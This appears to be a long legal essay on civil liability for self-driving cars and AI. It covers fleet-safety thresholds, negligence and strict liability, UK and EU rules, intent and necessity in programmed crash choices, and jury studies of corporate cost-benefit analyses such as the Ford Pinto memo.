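Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, thinks that the uniformity of a fleet should help the manufacturer. Human drivers drive differently, so after a crash a court has to reconstruct what one particular driver did. But a robotaxi fleet has in effect a single driver, the operating system. Geistfeld argues that a crash by a properly functioning car results from a systematic way of driving, which a court should judge by the record of the whole fleet. The circumstances of one crash are poor evidence of whether the system drives reasonably, just as one patient's death is poor evidence of whether a surgeon is competent.

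Geistfeld then proposes that a manufacturer has met its duty to design and program the cars reasonably if testing before sale provides enough data to show that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The manufacturer must also warn buyers that even a car in perfect working order will sometimes crash. Insurers can use the fleet's record to calculate a yearly premium for that risk, and Geistfeld would let the manufacturer satisfy its duty to warn by disclosing the premium. Pankey points out that buyers could also use the premium to compare the safety of different makes.

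A manufacturer that did all this would still face some claims. Geistfeld would hold it strictly liable for broken hardware, programming errors and, with a qualification, crashes caused by hackers. It would also be liable in negligence if it failed to treat consumers and bystanders equally when designing the system. This negligence rule matters for the robotaxi firm, which weighs pedestrians and passengers equally in emergencies but gives a pedestrian's injury a tenth of that weight when it sets speeds past schools. A child hit outside a school would seem to have a claim under Geistfeld's scheme, however good the fleet's record.

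Geistfeld wants the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to write the standards for testing and warnings. Pankey explains that manufacturers cannot tell from existing case law how many miles of testing are enough, and that the answer may differ from state to state. Geistfeld believes this uncertainty is delaying a technology that would save thousands of lives. Pankey likes the proposal but doubts that the agency will act on it soon.

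Marchant and Bazzi give a good reason to worry about judging crashes one at a time. A self-driving car can see more and react faster than a person, so after almost any collision a lawyer can argue that the car should have avoided it. A manufacturer's liabilities might therefore grow even as crashes decline. They describe a 2017 collision in San Francisco in which a motorcyclist ran into one of General Motors' self-driving cars. The police blamed only the motorcyclist, but GM settled, and his lawyer said he was satisfied with the result.

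However, Geistfeld's threshold compares the fleet's overall safety with that of human drivers, while Hand's formula compares the cost of a particular precaution with the expected cost of the injuries it would prevent. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 serious injuries over some distance and the robotaxi fleet causes 40. The fleet is two and a half times as safe, so it passes Geistfeld's threshold. But if the belt software would have prevented ten of those 40 injuries at a fifth of what the ten cost, the firm was still negligent under Hand's formula. Similarly, the owners of the *T.J. Hooper* probably could not have excused the missing radio by proving that they lost half as many barges as their competitors.

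Geistfeld could answer that courts are bad at redesigning a complicated system in hindsight, and that a change which would have prevented one crash may cause two others. He also wants regulators to require updates after sale, which would bring in many improvements without a lawsuit. This answer is persuasive when nobody knows how a change would affect the rest of the fleet's driving, but much less so when the firm could have tested a cheap precaution and didn't, or knew that the precaution worked. A good fleet record should therefore count as strong evidence of reasonable design, but a plaintiff should still be able to rebut it by pointing to such a precaution.

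*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) examines a problem with the Third Restatement, which treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. This definition works for an airbag, which either inflates when its sensor trips or doesn't. But engineers give driving software goals such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from what they intended. The manufacturer would be strictly liable for each one, however careful its design, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He would instead ask whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. That test is reasonable for passengers, who can read the warning and choose not to ride, but not for pedestrians, who never see it.

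### Safer on average, worse for some

A single safety figure for the whole fleet can hide a group that is worse off. In the town described earlier, some residents only cycle. If human drivers have the same record as the cars that always brake, the cars that swerve freely are 2.9 times as safe as human drivers, and those under the restricted rule, which forbids swerving when a cyclist is in the lane, are 2.3 times as safe. Both fleets pass Geistfeld's threshold, although swerving freely more than doubles the danger to cyclists.

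An injured cyclist might not do better under the ordinary risk-utility test. The obvious alternative design for her to propose is the restricted rule, but it causes about five more injuries across the town. The Third Restatement does not treat a design as safer if it creates equal or greater dangers elsewhere. She might argue that the firm failed to treat bystanders equally, and the firm would reply that its software gives a cyclist's injury the same weight as anyone else's. The outcome would depend on whether equal treatment means equal weights in the software or something closer to equal risks on the road. Her best hope is a third design, perhaps with a better sensor for bicycles, that protects her without hurting other people.

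Sometimes the firm could have foreseen the problem. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a podcast recorded in 2026, Geistfeld gives the example of a medical model trained only on white men. Its developer can foresee that the model will do badly with other patients and should take precautions. A robotaxi firm that trained its cars on very few examples of cyclists would be in much the same position, and it could not defend itself against the cyclist's claim by proving that every car in the fleet used the same model.

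Other proposed thresholds require more than a good average. The campaign group Families for Safe Streets wants driverless cars to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers on average and never worse in any one "operational design domain", according to Streetsblog SF's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026). A domain is a set of driving conditions, such as clear weather or roads without highways. This threshold would rule out a fleet that is more dangerous than human drivers in the rain, but perhaps not one that is more dangerous to cyclists in all weathers. In the presentation *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineering professor Koopman adds three requirements to a good overall record: the cars should not shift risk unfairly onto some people, they should not drive negligently, and rigorous engineering should give people grounds to expect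 them to be safe.

An accident involving a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, shows why Koopman's requirement about negligent driving matters. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that the car dragged a pedestrian pinned underneath it for 20 feet to the kerb. A human driver would probably have stopped. She received a settlement of roughly $10 million. Evidence that Cruise cars had fewer collisions than most drivers would have been a poor answer to her claim.

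Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has published the most extensive figures on a real fleet. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. This exceeds the 50% reduction that Geistfeld's threshold requires. For crashes causing serious injury or worse, Waymo reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes. These figures imply about three such crashes for Waymo, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The exact percentage is uncertain with so few crashes, but Waymo's true rate would have to be far higher than these figures suggest to fail the threshold.

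The breakdown by group is also favourable. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's figures through March 2026, which show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 84% fewer involving cyclists, with the same reduction for motorcyclists. So nothing in Waymo's published record suggests that the fleet protects its passengers at the expense of these road users, though a court might want separate figures for children or people in wheelchairs.

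An independent study also found Waymo's cars safer than human drivers, but by a smaller margin. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, about a third of the human rate of 4.06. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin is an exception. Austin accounts for only about 21 million of the 271 million miles in Waymo's own analysis, so even a poor result there would have little effect on the overall rate. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the record is weak evidence of how they would perform elsewhere.

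If courts accepted Geistfeld's argument, Waymo could probably rely on these figures to defend how its cars drive in general. It would still have to answer a claim from a passenger who could show that one inexpensive change would have saved her.

### Where the law stood in late 2026

No American authority had adopted Geistfeld's threshold by late 2026, but he was helping to write what may become the most influential guidance on the subject. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the law that courts often follow. In 2024 it announced a project on civil liability for AI with Geistfeld as a lead drafter, a role he now shares with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. According to the ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project covers bodily injury and property damage. That includes the passenger's broken back, but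 probably not the home-care recipient's lost hours. The Institute chose to draft "principles" because there were too few AI cases to restate existing law.

Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that about 60 advisers would discuss the first batch of drafts in late June 2026. He said the project would take about a decade, though courts might cite the drafts much sooner. He expects the duty of reasonable care to apply to anyone who distributes an AI system. He also suggests that when an AI agent takes over work from people, such as making financial transactions online, courts could hold it to the standard of a reasonable person. They could then judge the agent by its behaviour, as they judge people, without examining the model's inner workings. A good overall record would presumably not excuse a particular mistake by such an agent, just as thirty years without an accident does not excuse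 a driver who runs a red light.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a related California statute, AB 316, under which a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy alone as a defence. In California, the robotaxi firm therefore could not defeat the passenger's claim merely by saying that the car chose to swerve.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes the taskforce as a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts working under a government-backed programme. The taskforce concluded that England's existing law of contract, negligence and product liability can deal with harm from AI. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the statement, explains in *Who is liable if AI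 goes wrong?* (2026) that it covers harm that nobody intended. The taskforce therefore assumed there was no malice and still expected careless users of AI to be liable for foreseeable harm. The statement excludes the use of AI by public authorities, so it is of little help to the home-care recipient.

The taskforce had no simple test for how much care is enough. HSF Kramer, summarising an earlier draft, reports that courts would look at how the defendant chose its model and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. A firm that consistently used an unsuitable model could fail on both counts. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce thought developers or deployers were highly likely to be liable for an AI system's autonomous behaviour, unless that kind of behaviour was unforeseeable. Where nobody was at fault, victims generally bear their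 own losses. The main exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers strictly liable for defective goods. It can cover AI inside a physical product such as a car, but probably not software on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that gap.

For road accidents, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 generally requires the insurer of a self-driving car to compensate people the car injures while driving itself, without proof that anyone was careless. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with which cars may drive themselves. It requires the government to set safety principles aimed at a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make roads safer overall.

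The "careful and competent" driver is a more demanding standard than the average driver. Suppose drunk, speeding and distracted drivers cover 10% of all miles and cause 55% of serious crashes. Everyone else covers 90% of the miles and causes 45% of the crashes, so their crash rate per mile is half the average. A fleet twice as safe as the average driver would only match these careful drivers.

The European Union has moved furthest from fault-based liability. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the particular needs of the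 people a system is meant for and how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. If the manufacturer fails to comply with a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut this.

Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, and a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The directive also leaves room to argue about whether people are entitled to expect a safe fleet or a safe response in the emergency that injured them. The robotaxi firm would argue for a safe fleet, but even then it would be relying on its cars' safety record. Following the same rule in every car would help the firm only by showing that the car in the crash was no worse than the others.

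## If a system is programmed to harm one person rather than another, is the harm intended?

The robotaxi firm can answer the passenger's claims for negligence and defective design with arguments about costs, averages and the fleet's record. Those arguments matter much less if the firm harmed her intentionally, because the dispute is then no longer about whether it took sensible precautions. In tort law a person can intend a harm without wanting it, so it would not be enough for the firm to reply that nobody there wanted to hurt her.

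### Intent without malice

*A Restatement (Third) of Intentional Torts?* (Simons, 2006) explains that, under the Restatement (Third), people intend a result if they act for the purpose of producing it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. A contractor who knocks down a wall knowing that it will fall on a man asleep behind it intends the injury, even if he sincerely hopes that the man wakes up and walks away. The drafters put purpose and knowledge in separate subsections so that courts could choose to require purpose. An Ohio appeals court had already required it in 1994, when it held that knowledge was not enough for a claim over second-hand smoke.

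That claim was for *battery*, the tort of making harmful or offensive contact with someone who has not consented. American courts disagree about whether the defendant must intend the harm or offence, or only the contact. In Idaho, a piano teacher was liable for suddenly touching a student's back to demonstrate a technique, though the teacher meant no harm. In Colorado, an Alzheimer's patient who struck her caregiver was not liable, because she did not understand that the blow was offensive. Simons prefers the Idaho approach, partly because courts routinely hold practical jokers liable even when they expected the victim to laugh. In states that follow it, showing that nobody meant any harm is not enough to disprove intent.

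If knowledge is enough, however, almost every large manufacturer might seem to intend injuries. A company that sells a million kitchen knives knows that some customers will cut themselves badly. A comment in the Restatement avoids this result by limiting the knowledge test to defendants who know that their conduct will harm a particular victim, or someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. Simons thinks the knife company should not be liable for battery, and calls the limit imperfect but a good start.

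### A braking policy and a man on the pavement

Suppose the robotaxis always brake in a straight line. With 200 emergencies a year, each carrying a 60% chance of serious injury to a pedestrian, the firm should expect about 120 seriously injured pedestrians. Like the knife company, it doesn't know who they will be or where the accidents will happen. The same is true of the rule that injured the passenger. The firm can expect 22 passengers to be hurt in 200 swerves, but the risk to each is only 11%, far below substantial certainty, so the injured passenger's claim for battery would almost certainly fail.

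A harder case arises under the same rule if three people step out from behind the van and the car can avoid them only by mounting a pavement where a man is walking. Braking would give each of the three a 60% chance of serious injury, while mounting the pavement would spare them but give the man a 90% chance. The expected number of serious injuries is 1.8 if the car brakes and 0.9 if it mounts the pavement, so it steers into the man. Its sensors had detected him, and its software had estimated how likely the collision was to injure him seriously.

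The firm would say that when its engineers wrote the rule, they knew no more about who the man on the pavement would be than the knife company knew about who its customers would be. Coca-Vila (2017), in *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, points out that a programmer doesn't know who the victim will be or whether the car will ever face the situation. Hitting the man was also not the firm's purpose, since the car would have taken the same path if the pavement had been empty.

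The man might compare the firm to a householder who wires a shotgun to his front door. The householder doesn't know who will open the door, but he can hardly defend himself by saying that he had no particular burglar in mind. The robotaxi's rule also picks its victim by description: whoever is standing where a collision would do the least harm. But the householder wants to shoot somebody, and the firm has no such purpose. The man would have to prove knowledge instead, and no person at the firm knew he was there.

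He would have a strong claim if an employee in a control room had seen him on a screen and approved the manoeuvre. Without such an employee, he would need the court to treat the data in the car's computer as the firm's knowledge. The firm probably has the better argument under the present definition, but its position weakens as its software identifies people more precisely and its staff supervise the cars more closely.

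A low injury rate doesn't prove that a company meant no harm, either. Helmreich and Pritchard (2021), in *Against the Odds*, imagine a bus company called Breakout whose brakes fail in rare weather that affects at most one ride in 10,000. Safer brakes would cost nearly half its profits, so the risk is just low enough to satisfy Hand's formula. Breakout then buys a car service, discovers that the occasional bus crash brings the service customers, and keeps the buses running in the hope of more crashes. A company with the same brakes but without that motive would have the same injury rate, so a jury would need evidence of what the directors discussed to tell the two apart.

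### Is it ever lawful to kill one person to save others?

A defendant who did intend the harm might plead *necessity*, the defence that breaking the law was the only way to avoid something worse. This defence works fairly well when the harm is to property. In *Ruiz v Forman* (1974), a lorry driver who had damaged property to avoid a collision successfully defended a trespass claim. The robotaxi firm could raise a similar defence if the owner of the parked lorry sued.

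Courts have been far less willing to accept the defence when the defendant killed someone. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two starving sailors in a lifeboat killed and ate the cabin boy, who seemed likely to die anyway. An English court convicted them of murder.

An American court had faced a similar question in *United States v. Holmes* (1842), after sailors threw 14 passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. Justice Baldwin told the jury that the crew could keep enough sailors to handle the boat, but that the surplus sailors had no right to save themselves at the passengers' expense, because people who carry others for a fare owe them care even in a shipwreck. The robotaxi firm also carries people for a fare, so its passenger could cite Baldwin. But everyone in the lifeboat was crew or a passenger, whereas the man on the pavement has no contract with the firm and has done nothing to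 accept the risks of its business.

English judges allowed an exception in *Re A* (2001), which concerned the conjoined twins Gracie and Rosie Attard. Gracie's body was keeping both girls alive. An operation to separate them was certain to kill Rosie, but doctors gave Gracie a 94% chance of surviving it. Without the operation, they expected both girls to die before they were six months old. The Court of Appeal authorised the surgery, and Lord Justice Brooke relied expressly on necessity.

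The circumstances were very unusual. Rosie, through no fault of her own, was endangering her sister, and she would soon have died in any case. Judges heard the medical evidence and gave permission before anyone acted. The man on the pavement, by contrast, was not endangering the three people in the road, he would have walked home safely if the car had braked, and no public authority had approved the rule that sent the car into him.

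Many philosophers find the law's reluctance irrational. They argue that if the law exists to protect life and cannot protect everyone, it should at least let people save as many lives as possible. The legal scholar George Christie responds by considering what would follow if such a killing were justified. Lawyers distinguish a *justification*, which makes an act lawful, from an *excuse*, which leaves the act wrong but clears the person who did it. Bystanders may help with a justified act, and nobody may use force to prevent it. So if steering into the man were justified, a friend who tried to save him by pushing a rubbish bin into the car's path would be interfering with a lawful act. That is hard to accept, and it suggests that the man has a right not to be killed that the other three people's need for rescue does not override.

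Courts sometimes treat necessity as an excuse rather than a justification, reasoning that terror overwhelmed the defendant's will. This excuse would not cover an engineer who was not in terror when writing the rule.

### The programmer had no emergency

The same difficulty defeats the *sudden emergency* doctrine, under which courts judge people facing unexpected danger by what a sensible person would do under that pressure. Krauss, in *Freedom from Control, Freedom from Choice?*, retells *Cordas v. Peerless* (1941), a New York case about a taxi driver whom an armed robber in his cab threatened to shoot as a crowd chased them. The driver braked hard and jumped out of the moving cab, which mounted the pavement and hurt a mother and her two children. They sued for negligence and lost because Justice Carlin thought the driver had acted reasonably for a man in fear of his life.

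The robotaxi's engineers had months to choose their rule, and none of them was in danger. Coca-Vila observes that harm from a response programmed in advance can't be explained as an instinctive, uncontrollable reaction. The firm could fairly say that the car had only half a second and poor data, and a court should consider those limits when deciding how well the software ought to have performed. But those limits don't explain why the firm programmed the car to prefer the pavement.

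In *Cordas* the driver was also saving himself. Some writers would extend that privilege to robotaxi passengers by having cars always protect the people inside them. Coca-Vila rejects this, because a passenger's wish to survive cannot reduce the rights of someone walking along the pavement. He also rejects the proposal that cars should always minimise total damage, because social benefit does not justify harming someone who has nothing to do with the danger.

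Wu (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles, trolley problems, and the law*, asks whether a manufacturer would be liable to one person if it programmed a car to steer away from a large group and into that person. Wu concludes that it could be. Product liability law in some places may leave room for such a design, but the risk of liability remains, and neither necessity, self-defence nor sudden emergency provides an effective defence. (Self-defence seems especially hopeless in the pavement case, since the man was not threatening anyone.)

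Wu thinks that under current law a manufacturer minimises its legal risk by concentrating on avoiding collisions, and that only special legislation or regulation could properly protect a manufacturer that wants to build in ethical choices. This is a good incentive for most driving, but in the pavement case it gives the firm a reason to let the car brake and hit the three people, which doubles the expected number of serious injuries.

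### Germany's refusal to write the rule down

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a rule of this kind in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. Parliament had passed a law that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon against people on the ground. The court declared the law void, although it had nearly everything a defender of consistent rules could ask for. Parliament had fixed it in advance and in general terms, nobody wished the passengers any harm, and its purpose was to save lives.

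One reason was that the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it. The other was human dignity, which the German constitution places above every competing interest. The court held that the state would treat innocent passengers and crew as mere objects if it killed them to save others. It rejected the idea that people who board a plane agree to be shot down if someone hijacks it, calling this an "entirely preposterous fiction". It also gave no weight to the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it is left. The English judges in *Re A*, by contrast, had treated Rosie's short life expectancy as part of the case for operating.

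The court was also worried about uncertainty. Pilots and cabin crew had told it that people on the ground would usually be guessing about what was happening on board. But it accepted that shooting down an aircraft carrying only attackers could be compatible with their right to life, since they had created the danger and could end it by turning away.

The court left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order without legal authority. A minister who did so might escape punishment, but the constitution forbade parliament from enacting a general rule that made such killings lawful in advance.

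Germany's transport minister later appointed a commission on self-driving cars, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the same court. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) decided that cars must be programmed to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. When an accident is unavoidable, the software must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also thought genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, "cannot be clearly standardized". A driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court can decide that only afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, whereas a programmer would have to decide it beforehand for every case.

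However, the commission did not extend the aircraft ruling to every kind of crash software. It accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, because nobody knows at the time of programming who the victims will be. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. This is the prior-consent argument with the strict condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

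Swerving meets the condition in the town where everyone both walks and rides, but not in the town where some residents only cycle, because it raises their risk. Taken literally, the condition also excludes the rule against swerving when a cyclist is in the lane, because that rule lowers everyone else's risk but leaves the cyclists' risk unchanged. This reading seems too strict, since nobody is worse off under that rule than under braking.

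The commission also held that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't, and that lives may not be offset against each other even in an emergency. Both principles protect the man on the pavement. But the same instruction to minimise expected injuries reduces everyone's risk when the firm installs it and offsets one man against three people when the car reaches the van. The commission acknowledged that it had not agreed on cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many can be saved. The German government nonetheless adopted an action plan in August 2017 to implement the commission's rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

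### Do real cars choose victims at all?

Engineers often reply that these dilemmas have little to do with driving. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* argues that situations which force a choice between victims should be very rare, and that the prudent strategy is usually to drive carefully enough to avoid them or to stop quickly. A robotaxi that slows down beside parked vans may never have to choose between the road and the pavement. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) describes a related proposal that automated cars should follow the social contract that already governs driving. In 2017, the German commission noted that no car could yet assess the consequences of a crash as reliably as the textbook dilemmas assume. Sensors have improved since then, but a car that detects a figure behind a van still has to estimate what that person will do next.

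In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen accepts that real outcomes are almost always uncertain and that programmers make their choices long before any accident. Those choices still determine who bears the risk. Suppose a robotaxi overtakes a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. Leaving the cyclist an extra 30 centimetres cuts her risk of serious injury from 4 in a million to 1 in a million but raises the passenger's from 1 in a million to 2 in a million. If the fleet does this 10 million times a year, the wider gap prevents 30 serious injuries to cyclists and causes 10 to passengers. The car never selects a victim, and no court would call the ten injuries intentional. But an engineer chose the width of the gap, and an injured passenger or cyclist could challenge that choice as careless or as a defective design.

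Kauppinen thinks the choice should depend partly on who created the danger. In one of his examples, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck, and the driver can avoid them only by steering towards a man on the footpath. Kauppinen argues that she should not swerve, even to save three lives, because the students took a risk and the man did not. He contrasts them with three marathon runners who end up in front of a car because of a misleading sign.

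A car would struggle to tell the students from the runners. Kauppinen admits this and counts it as a reason to limit self-driving where there are many pedestrians. English courts are also reluctant to leave careless pedestrians to bear the cost of their mistakes. In *Eagle v Chambers* (2004), the Court of Appeal held a driver mostly responsible for hitting a woman who was walking dangerously along a dual carriageway, reasoning that cars are "potentially dangerous weapons". That ruling concerned compensation, but it is hard to reconcile with software that would aim at people because they had been careless.

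Kauppinen's default rule is easier to program. Under it, the car should place more of the risk on passengers than on innocent people outside, because passengers choose to use a dangerous machine. The rule supports the swerve that broke the passenger's back, and would support it even if her risk had been somewhat higher than the pedestrian's. A firm that adopted the rule would have to tell its customers that the car gives their injuries less weight than a stranger's. Coca-Vila describes the worry that few people will buy a car that might sacrifice them. He wants legislators, rather than manufacturers or owners, to decide how cars behave in such emergencies.

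## How do jurors and the public judge a tradeoff that was worked out in advance?

An engineer who decides how much room a car should leave a cyclist usually leaves a record of the decision. If an injured person sues, a jury may see that record. The record ought to help a firm that calculated correctly, because under Hand's formula from *Carroll Towing* a firm doesn't have to take a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. But American juries can also award *punitive damages*, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. These generally require something worse than carelessness, such as recklessness, and a written calculation can look to jurors like proof of such conduct.

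### The carmaker that did its sums

The economist Viscusi (2000) tested this in *Corporate Risk Analysis* on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. In the main scenarios, a carmaker had decided against a safer electrical system. It would have cost $400 per car, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life saved. Participants learned that the courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since fixed the design. They then read standard jury instructions and said whether they would award punitive damages, and how much.

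The versions differed in how the company had reached its decision. In one, it did no analysis and believed that the risk was not significant. In another, it compared costs and benefits, valuing each life at $800,000. In a third, it used $3 million, the federal road safety regulator's value at the time. At that value, ten lives were worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost, so by the regulator's method the company was right to leave the design alone.

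A follow-up, Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, added two versions. In one, a staff engineer did the analysis and the company never used it. In the other, the company explained that similar analyses had led it to strengthen its doors and improve stability, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, reports the results of both studies:

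| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per life | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per life | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with examples of safety improvements it had produced | 76% | $1 million |

So a sound analysis did not protect the company, and putting a higher value on life made the award larger. Viscusi attributes this to *anchoring*, in which people who have to name a figure without any scale start from a number they have already seen. If the company valued a life at $3 million, jurors may have felt that they had to award well above that amount to make the company more careful. In Viscusi's *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, 353 people received a formula for setting punitive damages,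 and many abandoned it for a figure from the plaintiff's lawyer or from press reports of similar awards.

Anchoring probably explains much of the jump to $10 million. It explains less of the rise from $1 million to $3.5 million, because every group had seen the $800,000 figure. People seem to have objected to the company using that figure as the price of a life.

The last row of the table is the closest these experiments come to testing a defence of consistency. The company could show that it had applied the same method to other decisions and that the method had sometimes called for spending money. This brought the median award back down to that of a company that had done no analysis, but three-quarters of participants still wanted to punish the company.

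### Were the jurors making a mistake?

Viscusi thinks so, and partly blames hindsight. After a death, jurors weigh a person's life against a cheap part, whereas the company had to weigh the cost of fitting the part to every car against a small risk to each driver. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the findings for the sake of argument but doubts this explanation. Hindsight bias means overestimating how likely an event had seemed before it happened. Everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, so hindsight cannot easily explain why the groups differed, and Viscusi did not show that people who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests that some of the result may come from a conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of blame.

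The scenarios also differ in a legally important way. The company without an analysis thought the risk was insignificant, while the companies that relied on one had put a price on the deaths they expected. Recklessness depends on awareness of the risk, so it was not obviously irrational to judge those companies more severely. Viscusi reports that after a Georgia trial over a fire in a General Motors pickup truck, jurors repeatedly told an interviewer that "they knew".

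The company's calculation was also less sound than it looked. Viscusi himself says that economists' estimates from around that time valued a life at about $7 million. By that estimate, the safer design was worth $70 million, so the company should have spent the $40 million on it. Participants couldn't have known this, but it makes them a poor example of jurors punishing a company for the right decision.

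*Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson 2003) discusses another of Viscusi's experiments, in which an airline declined to spend $2,000 repairing a cargo door when the expected loss was $1,500. Under Hand's formula that is not even negligent, yet 84% of participants awarded punitive damages. Feigenson replies that they may have held a different standard, under which a firm must take a practicable precaution unless its cost is out of proportion to the risk. About 90 judges considered the same scenarios, and roughly 30% of them awarded punitive damages, rising to 69% in the version where 290 people died. If so many judges depart from the formula, it is hard to attribute the participants' answers to ignorance of the law.

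Reid Hastie and Viscusi tested the effect of hindsight in a related experiment. Some participants had to decide whether a railroad should stop using a dangerous stretch of track. Others learned that a train had derailed there and decided whether to award punitive damages. Among ordinary citizens, 33% decided against the railroad before the accident and 67% after it, compared with 15% and 25% of judges. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that judges should decide punitive damages instead of juries.

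Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, obtained the materials and found that the two groups had read different facts. The people judging beforehand learned that derailments usually do little damage and that an accident might disrupt a trout hatchery. Those judging afterwards did not get the reassurance about derailments. They read that the hatchery was devastated, and that the railroad had already been found negligent. Lempert also points out that some participants had answered as ordinary citizens and not as jurors. Among those asked to act as jurors, the increase was only from 37% to 59%. Their average estimate of the chance of a serious accident rose by 19 percentage points, and the judges' estimate rose by 16, so the two groups were not very different on the measure closest to hindsight bias. (Exxon, which was facing $5 billion in punitive damages over the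 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, helped to fund the research. Lempert thinks this is a reason to check it carefully but not to dismiss it.)

Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, reply that the comparison between judges and citizens is fair because both groups read the same materials. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but it does not correct the estimate of how much hindsight affects either group.

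### From a short scenario to a real verdict

These studies can show that one detail changes people's answers, but they are much worse at predicting what a jury would decide after several days of witnesses and lawyers, followed by private deliberation. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticises a group of similar experiments for leaving out most of a trial. One experiment summarised a trial over a defective medicine cap in thirteen sentences, only two of which gave the manufacturer's side. In an experiment on anchoring, participants heard the plaintiff's proposed figure but none from the defence, although other studies had found that a defence figure reduces the anchoring effect.

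Actual juries award punitive damages far less often than Viscusi's participants did. Feigenson cites a study of 74 American counties between 1988 and 1990, in which plaintiffs who won product liability cases received punitive damages 8.6% of the time. The comparison with the experiment's 85% is rough, because many of those plaintiffs probably had no evidence of recklessness. The median punitive award in the experiment was $10 million, or 12.5 times the compensation, while Vidmar's figures for Florida show a median ratio of 0.8 in product liability cases. At least half of the twenty largest punitive awards in Florida led to a reduced payment or none.

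Rare awards can still affect what firms do. Reason's *Courting Stupidity* (2003) argues that the mere possibility of an extreme verdict influences negotiations in the many cases that settle.

### What the Pinto and Malibu memos said

Ford wrote a memo comparing the cost of an $11 repair with the cost of burn deaths. Viscusi explains that it concerned fires after rollovers and that Ford prepared it because the regulator was considering a new safety rule. In the best-known story about a calculated tradeoff, a version of which MacCoun repeats, Ford worked out that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than repairing its Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The memo put the cost of the change at $137.5 million and the benefit at just under $50 million. At $11 a vehicle, that cost would cover 12.5 million vehicles, far more than the number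 of Pintos.

The memo is bad even without the embellishment. It valued each burn death at $200,000, based on what courts typically awarded a dead person's estate, mostly for lost income. Such an award replaces some of the family's money, but it is a poor measure of what people would pay to avoid burning to death.

The lawsuit behind the story, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, arose from a 1972 crash that killed a Pinto's driver and badly injured Richard Grimshaw, her thirteen-year-old passenger. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, later reduced to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, relying on evidence that Ford knew from its own crash tests that the tank was dangerous and had put off inexpensive improvements. That conduct would have deserved punishment even if nobody at Ford had written the rollover memo.

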